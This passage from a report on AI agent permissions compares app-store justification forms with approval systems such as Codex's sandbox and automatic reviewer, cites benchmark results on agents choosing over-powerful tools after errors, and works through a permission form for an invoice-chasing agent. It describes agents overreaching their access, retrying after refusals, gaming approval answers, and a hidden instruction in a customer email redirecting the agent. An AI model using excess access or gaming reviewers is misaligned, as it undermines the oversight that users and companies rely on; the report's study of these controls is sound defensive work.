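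The rule against apps using the accessibility service to plan their own actions is harder to enforce than the ban on permissions for loan apps. A scripted app and an AI agent request the same service in the manifest, so a reviewer can't detect a violation there. In Google's preview of the form for ordinary apps, developers tick broad purposes such as "app functionality", with no question about whether the app plans its own actions. An agent's developer might answer every question truthfully without disclosing the planning. A reviewer would have to spot it in the required video or in the code, but if an AI model on the company's server chose the steps, the code on the phone might show only that the app receives commands.

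### A browser assistant's reasons

Some AI assistants control a browser through a Chrome extension, whose maker must complete the Chrome Web Store's usual form. Adom, a company that makes AI tools for designing electronics, has an extension that lets its AI assistant use a software developer's own browser, including sites where that person is already signed in. Adom's *Permission Justifications* contains the company's prepared answers to the form. The table shows four of them, each with a question a reviewer could ask.

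| Permission | Adom's reason | Question for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | To save files the user asks for, such as datasheets | Does it ever download anything else? |
| Cookies | To use sites where the user is signed in, and to sign out when asked | Would the browser send the login cookies anyway? |
| Debugger | To click, type, take screenshots, run code and read error logs | Could a narrower permission do some of this? |
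| All sites | To work on any site the user is building, testing or signing into | Could it ask for each site when it first needs it? |

As in lgug2z's case, the browser may send the login cookie without the cookies permission. Deleting cookies to sign a user out would need the permission, but that is a much smaller feature.

Adom justifies all-sites access by arguing that no fixed list could cover every site a developer might build. That is a good argument against a list written in advance, but the extension could instead ask for access to one site at a time. Extensions can request some permissions while running, as Maddock's eventually did. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an AI precedent in Codex, where access to a new website can require approval. Users of Adom's extension would see more requests, but the assistant would not start with access to sites such as their bank's.

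Chrome's single-purpose rule does little to narrow these requests. Adom says its extension's purpose is to let an AI assistant "navigate, screenshot, inspect, fill, click, and debug" so that the assistant and the developer can build and test web software. That list covers most of what people do in a browser, so once a reviewer accepts that purpose, nearly every permission is necessary. Adom itself argues that without the debugger, cookies and access to all sites, the extension would be only "a worse screenshot tool".

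Adom's general purpose makes each permission look essential under Google's core functionality test. Tasker had the opposite problem, because its purpose was so general that each feature looked minor. For programs this general, the result depends heavily on how broadly the developer words the purpose and the reviewer reads it.

Adom also promises to use its access only when the user gives a command. For an ordinary extension, a reviewer could test that by checking whether anything happens without a click. But one command to an AI assistant can lead to many steps that the user didn't choose or foresee.

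Two papers explain why this problem goes beyond browsers. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) points out that phone apps have well-defined uses, while MCP servers connect agents to a computer's resources for varied tasks, which makes it hard to set the right limits in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) adds that an agent has no developer who knows the task and can write an access policy for it, only a user who may know little about security. Both points favour asking for the reason once there is a task to compare it with.

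### Reasons written by the agent

Codex already does this. It works in a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the usual setting lets it read files, and edit files and run commands in the project folder, but not use the network. A request to go further works like this:

1. Codex needs to do something the sandbox blocks, such as downloading a software library.
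2. It asks for approval of that command, and can attach a short reason.
3. The user decides, or a second AI agent does if the user has turned on automatic review.
4. Codex runs the command if the answer is yes. If the reviewing agent refuses, Codex must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user.

A change to Codex's code, *refactoring with_escalated_permissions to use SandboxPermissions instead*, includes instructions for the model to explain in one sentence why it needs the extra access. Other wording in the code calls for a question to the user instead, such as whether to download what a project needs. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a guide for developers who build programs around Codex, lists the reason as optional in the requests those programs receive.

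Such a sentence may add little. Lin, in *[app-server] feat*, gives an example in which Codex requests permission to create a file in a temporary folder, with the reason "Need to create file in /tmp which is outside workspace sandbox". This explains why Codex needs permission, but not why the task requires the file or why the project folder wouldn't do. Lin was demonstrating a software feature, so the example may not be typical, but the instruction to give one sentence doesn't require a better reason.

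A person deciding whether to approve an action by Codex can see the exact command, which app store reviewers don't have. An app developer's reason has to cover everything the app will do with a permission for months or years, while Codex's reason covers one action, so a knowledgeable user can compare it directly with the command.

That advantage shrinks when an approval covers more than one action. Users can approve a type of action for a whole session, and organizations can write standing rules about which commands need no approval. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) includes some of the company's own rules, each with a written justification. One rule lets Codex view and list pull requests (PRs), which are proposed code changes, on GitHub. The rule is narrow, but its justification, "Allows read-only GitHub PR inspection", describes the access without explaining why anyone needs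 it.

Standing rules can also forbid commands. OpenAI's guidance suggests using the justification for such a rule to recommend an alternative where there is one, such as a different search program. Codex may then show that advice when it rejects a command, whereas Google gave KDE Connect's developers no such advice.

### Who approves the request

By default, today's AI tools and agents leave access decisions to users, who tire of making them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes "consent erosion", in which people choose "Always Allow" or keep clicking "Allow Once" without checking what they are allowing, so the agent's access gradually grows beyond what they meant to give.

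One answer is to let users write rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with case-by-case approval and an automatic mode, in a test with 113 people who had no professional software background. The rules led to fewer interruptions than case-by-case approval, but they blocked less overreach than either alternative and didn't reliably save time overall. Making decisions earlier therefore doesn't necessarily improve them, and it requires users to imagine requests that they could otherwise judge as they arrived.

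In OpenAI's automatic review, a second agent decides whether an action can run. It receives the request, the user's messages, and the recent tool calls and their results. It can allow low-risk and medium-risk actions, but it can allow a high-risk action only if the user has sufficiently authorized it, and it must refuse critical-risk actions. If the review itself fails, the action doesn't run.

A reviewing agent may give little weight to the requesting agent's own reason. *guardian initial feedback / tweaks* (Cunningham, March 2026) describes an early version in which, when Codex retried a blocked command, the reviewing agent received the real sandbox or network error but not Codex's written justification as part of the retry context. According to OpenAI's current guide, the reviewing agent sees the exact approval request, which may include the reason. The early design makes sense if the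 aim is to judge evidence that the requester can't reword. Google's request for a video serves a similar purpose.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions went to review and the reviewing agent refused seven, about 1% of those reviewed. Like Google's yearly counts of refusals, this figure doesn't show how much excess access was allowed.

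An app developer who resubmits a rejected app may wait days or weeks, while an agent can try another command seconds after a refusal. Codex therefore stops its current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. If the user overrides a refusal, the approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewing agent can still refuse that retry.

### How much excess access agents have

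Agents usually work through accounts and permissions that companies set up for people and ordinary software, and much of that access was already excessive. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, which do jobs such as testing new code. The study found that 99.8% had more access than they needed. The paper also cites a security vendor's analysis, which found that accounts in companies' cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions.

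These figures suggest what excess permissions an AI agent may inherit, though they don't measure agents themselves. Much of the excess has caused little trouble because the people and programs that have it never use it, but an agent might use it when looking for a way to finish a task.

The evidence on tool servers is less precise. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* found that they often had excessive privileges and accessed sensitive parts of the system without proper justification or the user's knowledge. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, present software that checks a server's code for risky abilities and then runs the server in isolation to see what it does. This can show that a server is able to delete files or run commands, but not whether that access is excessive, since some servers, such as file managers,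 need to delete files.

The benchmark ToolPrivBench avoids that difficulty by making the powerful tools unnecessary. Each of its 544 scenarios has six tools that could complete the task, three ordinary and three with more power than the task needs. One task is to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools go through the company's personnel system with its usual checks, while one of the powerful tools writes directly to the database and skips them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports that in the original study, six of 11 agents chose a tool with too much power in more than 30% of cases.

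### Telling agents how powerful their tools are

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, used the same scenarios to test whether agents would choose better if they knew how much power each tool had. They labelled every tool as read, write or administer and gave it a cost from 1 to 10. They tested eight models with the labels, with an instruction to use the least powerful tool that would work, with both, and with neither. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error and the second succeeded, so one retry was always enough.

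The table gives the results for the five larger models. "Too early" means the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

| Model | Too early: no help | Labels | Instruction | Both | Finished without a powerful tool: no help | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
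| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

The labels reduced early use of powerful tools in every model where it was common enough to measure a change. A note of the same length about response times didn't help any model and made DeepSeek worse by 12 percentage points, so the improvement came from the information about power.

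But labels alone often delayed use of the powerful tool instead of preventing it. For Qwen3.5, early use fell by 19.3 points while late use rose by 15.1. In one scenario, the model had to publish an article. Without labels or instruction, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools first and then used the same powerful one. It retried the first tool, which worked, only when it had both labels and instruction.

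Claude's completion rate was low because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. The instruction alone raised its rate of finishing without a powerful tool to 30.0%, more than the instruction and labels did together. The instruction alone also worked better than the combination for GPT-5.2, raising its rate to 68.9%.

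Most of the excess seems to have come from errors. When Parkinson and colleagues ran two smaller Qwen models without any failures, the models used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. With failures, they used one too early in 56.6% and 63.4%. A reviewer approving these agents' plans in advance might have seen no problem, because the agents sought more access only after the plan had gone wrong.

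The benchmark favours caution more than real work would, because real tools sometimes stay broken and real tasks sometimes need the more powerful tool. None of the eight models was among the most capable available when they were tested in October 2026, so newer models may behave differently. The study also never required agents to explain their choices. Requiring them to write why a less powerful tool wouldn't do would show whether giving a reason changes the choice or merely produces an excuse for it.

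### Working out the least access for a task

Other researchers limit the agent's access from outside instead of leaving the choice to the agent, so the limits hold even if it ignores its instructions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides the problem into five levels. The table applies them to the trip-booking agent from the start of the report, which needs one confirmation email.

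| Level | What the system limits | Trip-booking example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools the agent can see | Mail search, but not sending or deleting |
| Use | Whether this step needs the tool | Search only while looking for the booking |
| Details | What the tool may act on | Messages from the airline only |
| Results | How much comes back | Flight number and times, not the whole email |
| Helpers | What a second agent receives | The travel dates, without access to the mailbox |

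Parkinson and colleagues describe four existing systems that control an agent's access at different levels. Progent applies written rules to each tool call. Conseca generates a policy for each task. MiniScope arranges permissions in a hierarchy and gives the agent only those the task requires. AgenTRIM changes which tools the agent can use at each step.

*SkillScope* (2026) applies the idea to skills, packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities. It generates tasks that people might use a skill for, then tests whether each sensitive action is necessary and authorized for them. If an action isn't, the software restricts it to run only when the user's task calls for it. A skill for managing documents might then upload a file when the user asks to share it, but not when they ask for a summary. App store permissions rarely make this distinction, because they allow or forbid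 the upload for the whole app.

One reason for such systems is that they save work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies give employees access by job role because nobody could reset it for every task. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so a system can work out the permissions for each one. The agent then can't misuse passwords it never received. The paper concludes that limiting access to each task is feasible but not yet ready for general use.

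The text of the user's request is also a weak point. "Sort out my flight to Lisbon" could mean finding the booking, choosing a seat or paying for a new ticket, and each needs different access. The system may guess too narrowly and block the task, or too broadly and expose what it was meant to protect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* raises this problem about PAuth, which derives permissions from parts of the user's request. The paper also warns that an attacker who manipulates the prompt may get the system to grant more access than the user intended.

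The same review finds that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate these systems. It recommends counting false denials, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. AgenTRIM's evaluation, for instance, used a set of tasks built around attacks. A system that blocked the mailbox completely would get a perfect score on a test that counted only email thefts, even though it could never find the flight.

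## A justification form for an AI plan, worked through

An agent's plan lists the steps it proposes to take. It covers more than a single Codex command but much less than an app's permission request. It is detailed enough to show what each kind of access is for, and a reviewer can read it before the agent changes anything.

This example is hypothetical. A small design firm tells its agent to chase every invoice more than 30 days overdue. There are 12. The owner is away until Monday and wants the reminders to go out today.

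### The form

The agent plans six steps and asks for a different kind of access for each.

| Access | Step that needs it | Scope | Duration | Narrower alternative, and why it fails | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read invoices | List the overdue ones | Overdue invoices only: customer, billing address, amount, due date | 1 hour | The monthly report leaves out billing addresses | Nothing changes |
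| 2. Read bank payments | Drop invoices already paid | Incoming payments, last 60 days | 1 hour | The accounting program marks invoices as paid only once a week | Nothing changes |
| 3. Read email | Find disputes and promised payment dates | Whole mailbox | 1 day | A search for invoice numbers misses replies that leave the number out | Nothing changes |
| 4. Send email | Send the reminders | The firm's template, to the billing address on each invoice | 1 day | Drafts would wait until Monday | Up to 12 emails |
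| 5. Add notes to invoices | Record each reminder | A dated note on the 12 invoices | 1 day | Colleagues would not see a separate list | Up to 12 notes |
| 6. Make bank payments | Refund customers who paid twice | Up to $500 per customer | 30 days | Telling the owner would delay the refunds | Some customers get money back |

The scope, duration and expected effect explain the request and also set limits that software can enforce, for example by withdrawing access after an hour or stopping the agent if it tries to send a 13th email. The column on alternatives follows Google's forms for photos and contacts. It helps reviewers catch requests like the login-code app's, where the stated reason was true but a less sensitive option would have worked.

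### How published proposals differ

Several published proposals contain parts of this form. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes a tool that has coding agents annotate their plans with their assumptions, the alternatives they rejected, and tests that show whether each phase is finished. The developer can comment on or reject any of these before work starts. The annotations cover how the agent will change the code, but not why it needs a particular permission.

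Some evidence suggests that agents follow what such plans contain. In a study, 16 developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex. When agents carried out the plans, they followed 31 of the 33 commitments that developers had added to Waypoint plans, compared with 11 of 18 in the ordinary plans. The comparison is rough because the two sets of commitments differed.

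Other proposals list what a program may access without giving reasons. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) designed an Android-style manifest for MCP servers, along with software that stops a server from exceeding its manifest. They generated manifests automatically and sent 96 to the servers' developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes. But like an app's manifest, each one covers everything the server may do, whatever the task. An example manifest in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) adds an expiry time and the publisher's digital signature.

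*Agent Contracts* (2026) covers a whole task, setting out the agent's tools, a budget for resources such as computing, and measurable criteria for success. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) is closer to the invoice form because every step of a plan declares the capabilities it needs and the side effects it should have, though not a narrower alternative. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) has websites make the declaration instead, by publishing a file that lists what agents may do there.

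Two draft internet standards do include a reason. White's *AAuth* (2025) proposed that an agent give one when it asks for a user's consent. IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a working draft, has an optional free-text justification, with the example "Find available meeting times". The draft has only a "TODO" where it should recommend sections for this text. The columns of the invoice form could serve as those sections.

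### Judging the six requests

The five questions Bankhead listed for text and call-log permissions need one change for an AI plan. Instead of asking how important a permission is to the app's core functionality, as Google did, the reviewer can ask how important it is to the task the user set. An agent doesn't write its own task, so it has less room than Adom did to define the purpose broadly.

The form works best when the task is precise. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI models requests in areas such as banking and healthcare, and compared the tools they used with the minimum needed. The models kept almost exactly to the minimum when requests were precise, but used about 2.7 times as many tools when requests were vague.

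| Access | Would the owner expect it? | Benefit | Importance to the task | Risk if all such plans had it | Narrower alternative? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read invoices | Yes | Shows who owes money | Essential | Low | No | Granted |
| 2. Read bank payments | Probably | Avoids chasing people who have paid | High | Moderate | None obvious | Granted |
| 3. Read email | Customers' replies, but not all mail | Avoids chasing disputed bills | High | High | Yes, search by sender | Narrowed |
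| 4. Send email | Yes | Customers get reminders | Essential | Low with fixed text and addresses | Not before Monday | Granted |
| 5. Add notes | Yes | Colleagues know who got a reminder | Moderate | Low | No | Granted |
| 6. Make payments | No | Faster refunds | None | High | Yes, tell the owner | Refused |

The reviewer grants permission to send email because the agent can't do the task on time without it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes that an agent should never combine untrusted content, sensitive data and a way to send information out in the same session. The invoice plan combines all three, which a reviewer could miss by looking at each request separately. A customer's email could contain hidden instructions to send the firm's accounts to a stranger. If ordinary software fills in the fixed template and takes the address from the invoice, the agent can't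 follow those instructions. At worst, it might skip a reminder or send one to somebody who disputes the bill. Under the paper's proposal, the owner would still have to approve the plan as an exception.

The reviewer limits the agent's email access to messages the 12 customers have sent since their invoice dates. Customers do leave out invoice numbers, as the agent says, but that only rules out searching by invoice number. If the email provider only offers access to the whole mailbox, a tool between the agent and the mailbox would have to apply this limit.

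The reviewer refuses the request to make payments because the owner asked the agent to collect money, not pay it out. The agent's answer also shows that the alternative works, only more slowly. If the owner wanted to issue a refund, the agent could ask to make one payment of a stated amount to a named customer. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a system that could enforce this limit by blocking a payment if the account or amount doesn't match the task.

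The notes are a borderline case. The agent could send every reminder without them, so they would fail a strict test of core functionality. A form for plans could instead use a rule that weighs all five answers. The reviewer would refuse or narrow a request if a narrower alternative would work, and otherwise accept more risk only for more important access. The notes pass under this rule because they are useful and carry little risk.

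Even a careful review of all six requests assumes that the agent has chosen the right plan. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege, giving no more access than a job requires, begins with the choice of plan. The agent should first look for an adequate plan that uses only the access it already has, and request more only if there is none. If the firm's accounting program can send reminders itself, a plan that uses this feature doesn't need permission to send email. The form should therefore also ask whether a different plan would need less access.

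### Checks that do not rely on the written reason

**Each access should match a step.** Software can reject any access that no step uses. This check would still pass the payment request, because the agent put a refund step in the plan, much as lgug2z added pointless code to keep a Chrome permission. The steps therefore have to match the task too.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* tested software that predicts which permissions a task needs from its wording, without any explanation from the agent. On 100 test tasks, a small specialized model allowed at least one unnecessary permission in 23% of cases and left out at least one necessary permission in 21%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, the figures were 42% and 11%. The paper had set a limit that a company could rely on such software to block access only if it left out a necessary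 permission in no more than 10% of tasks. Both models exceeded that limit at these settings, but they could still help a reviewer choose which requests to examine.

**Software can compare the plan with similar ones.** Suppose only four of 200 earlier plans for chasing invoices asked to make payments. The software could flag the payment request for that reason alone. As with apps and extensions, this comparison misses any excess that most plans share, and agents may share a lot of it. Zhang and colleagues found that, for an average pair of models, 76% of the unnecessary tools used by either were used by both. If one agent asks for the whole mailbox, others probably will too, so the request would look normal. Comparing the request with what earlier agents used would be better. If they opened only messages from overdue customers, the request for the whole mailbox would stand out.

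To test whether the agent needs wider access for the email step, the system could run the step with only a search by sender. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the mail server might have been busy. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the ToolPrivBench benchmark, shows how agents react to temporary errors. Of 544 scenarios, GPT-5.2 chose a needlessly powerful tool immediately in five, in 13 after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 after trying two. The system should therefore count a failure as evidence for wider access only if its own log shows that the access limit caused it.

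A successful trial can also mislead. If a customer uses a personal address to dispute a bill, the search by sender will miss the message and the agent will finish without noticing. Trials also work better for reading than for sending or paying, because the system would need test accounts for those actions.

**Comparing the access granted with the access used can narrow the next request.** If the log shows that the agent looked up bank payments from only the 12 overdue customers, the next plan could ask for those payments alone. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* would regularly propose removing permanent access that an agent doesn't use, and would let the agent give up temporary access early. In its worked example, an agent fixing code keeps permission to make changes for six minutes instead of 20.

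This check can find access that an agent never uses, but an agent may also use access it doesn't need. When Zhang and colleagues allowed models more tools than they needed, the models made more unnecessary calls, roughly in proportion to the number of extra tools. An agent with access to the whole mailbox may search all of it even when the task doesn't require that.

### How much work, and how many mistakes

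Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000 plans a day with six requests each, and a reviewer spends two minutes on each request. The reviews would take 200 hours a day, or 25 people working eight hours each. The two minutes are an assumption, but the resulting 12 minutes per plan is plausible. In the Waypoint study, reviewing and revising a plan, including the agent's revision time, took an average of 8.2 minutes in the ordinary planning mode and 18.0 minutes with annotations.

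Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They found that users often had to either do this work themselves, by answering frequent prompts, or leave it to AI reviewers that offered little transparency or control.

Now suppose that 20% of the requests are over-requests, and that reviewers catch 70% of these and wrongly refuse 5% of the rest.

| | Requests | Refused | Approved |
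|---|---|---|---|
| Over-requests | 1,200 | 840 | **360** |
| Sound requests | 4,800 | **240** | 4,560 |
| Total | 6,000 | 1,080 | 4,920 |

Review cuts the share of granted access that is excessive from 20% to about 7%, but more than a fifth of the refusals are mistakes. If the errors are spread at random, about 217 of the 1,000 plans lose at least one kind of access they need, and about 310 get at least one kind they should not have.

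These results depend heavily on how often agents ask for too much. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents used a needlessly powerful tool in anywhere from under 10% to almost 65% of scenarios, depending on the model. If only 5% of requests were excessive, the same reviewers, working just as carefully, would catch 210 excessive requests and wrongly refuse 285 sound ones, so most of their refusals would be wrong.

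The 70% catch rate may also be optimistic. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, and six described skimming plans, limiting their review time or passing straight through the review. One had learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. At that rate, reviewers would refuse only 420 of the 6,000 requests, so at least 780 over-requests would pass even if every refusal was correct.

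A permitted-use list would reduce the work, because software would approve any request that fitted an entry. Each entry would set a purpose, a scope and a time limit. One entry might allow sending a single template reminder to the billing address on an overdue invoice. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a similar idea, preapproved templates for common tasks, which are less flexible but easier to verify.

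Suppose 4,000 of the sound requests and 200 of the over-requests fit the list. An over-request might fit if, for example, the accounting program could have sent the reminder itself. The company could ask reviewers to judge the remaining 1,800 requests, or it could refuse them all.

| | Reviewers judge everything | List first, reviewers judge the rest | List only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review hours a day | 200 | 60 | 0 |
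| Over-requests that pass | 360 | 500 | 200 |
| Sound requests refused | 240 | 40 | 800 |

Using the list first cuts the work by 70% and mistaken refusals by five sixths. It also lets through 140 more over-requests, because nobody examines those that fit an entry. Reviewers could offset this by spending some of the saved time on the harder requests. If four minutes per request allowed them to catch 90% of the over-requests they saw, only 300 would pass in total, and the reviews would take 120 hours a day. Relying on the list alone stops the most over-requests, but many sound plans would fail because their use was not yet listed, as Tasker's first application did.

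Agents may also ask for less if they know the rules before they plan. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that when three coding products each repeated 128 tasks with explicit rules about what they were authorized to do, they never proposed an action outside those rules in any of the 384 runs. A company's list would have to be just as clear, and its entries narrow, because models tend to use any extra access they get.

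### Objections to the form

Having to fill in a form may deter developers, but an agent can write six plausible reasons in seconds. When Zhang and colleagues had models justify each tool they planned to use, the models' unnecessary access to personal data rose by 9%. When the models had to remove unnecessary tools without writing justifications first, that access fell by 36%. Doing both reduced it by 43%, although the share of necessary tools that the models used also fell, from 94% to 89%. An agent should therefore have to remove unnecessary requests before it submits the form.

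Experiments with phone users suggest that a good reason can also sway the person who reads it, and an attacker may have influenced the reason through a hidden instruction. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* recommends building the explanation from facts the permission system already holds, such as the task and the access requested. The owner of the design firm would then see that an agent told to chase invoices is requesting permission to make payments for 30 days, before reading anything the agent wrote about refunds. The IETF draft, by contrast, recommends showing users the agent's justification.

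Agents may also learn which answers get approved. This matters less when software enforces the answer, because an agent that promises 12 emails only because small numbers get approved can still send only 12. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) describes a related safeguard, in which software checks an action's stated conditions before each call. For the invoice agent, it could check that a bill was still unpaid just before sending the reminder. Answers about narrower alternatives are easier to fake, because software can't enforce a claim that something else would not have worked. The best way to test such a claim is a trial run.

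Another objection is that an agent can't always predict what it will need. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) points out that permissions granted at installation assume the necessary resources are known beforehand, while agents often discover what they need during the task. Suppose a customer replies that bills should now go to a different address. The agent could submit one new row for that address instead of a whole new form. The IETF draft already describes how the user and agent could negotiate such a request. The user can question it, and the agent can answer, replace it with a narrower one or withdraw it. The draft recommends a limit of five rounds. The new row should also show which message prompted it, since a notice of a new address could be an attempt at fraud. One extra request per plan would add about 33 hours to the 200 hours of daily review.

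Finally, tight limits will break some tasks. In the calculation above, about one plan in five lost access it needed. But a refusal doesn't have to stop the whole plan, and some mistakes are much less serious than others. Without permission to make refunds, the invoice agent can still send every reminder. With the narrower search of the mailbox, it may chase a customer who has disputed the bill, but the owner can apologize. A payment to the wrong person may be impossible to recover. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* describes software that requires more confidence to grant a high-risk permission than a low-risk one. A reviewer could do the same by approving a doubtful request to read a few invoices but refusing a doubtful request to make payments.
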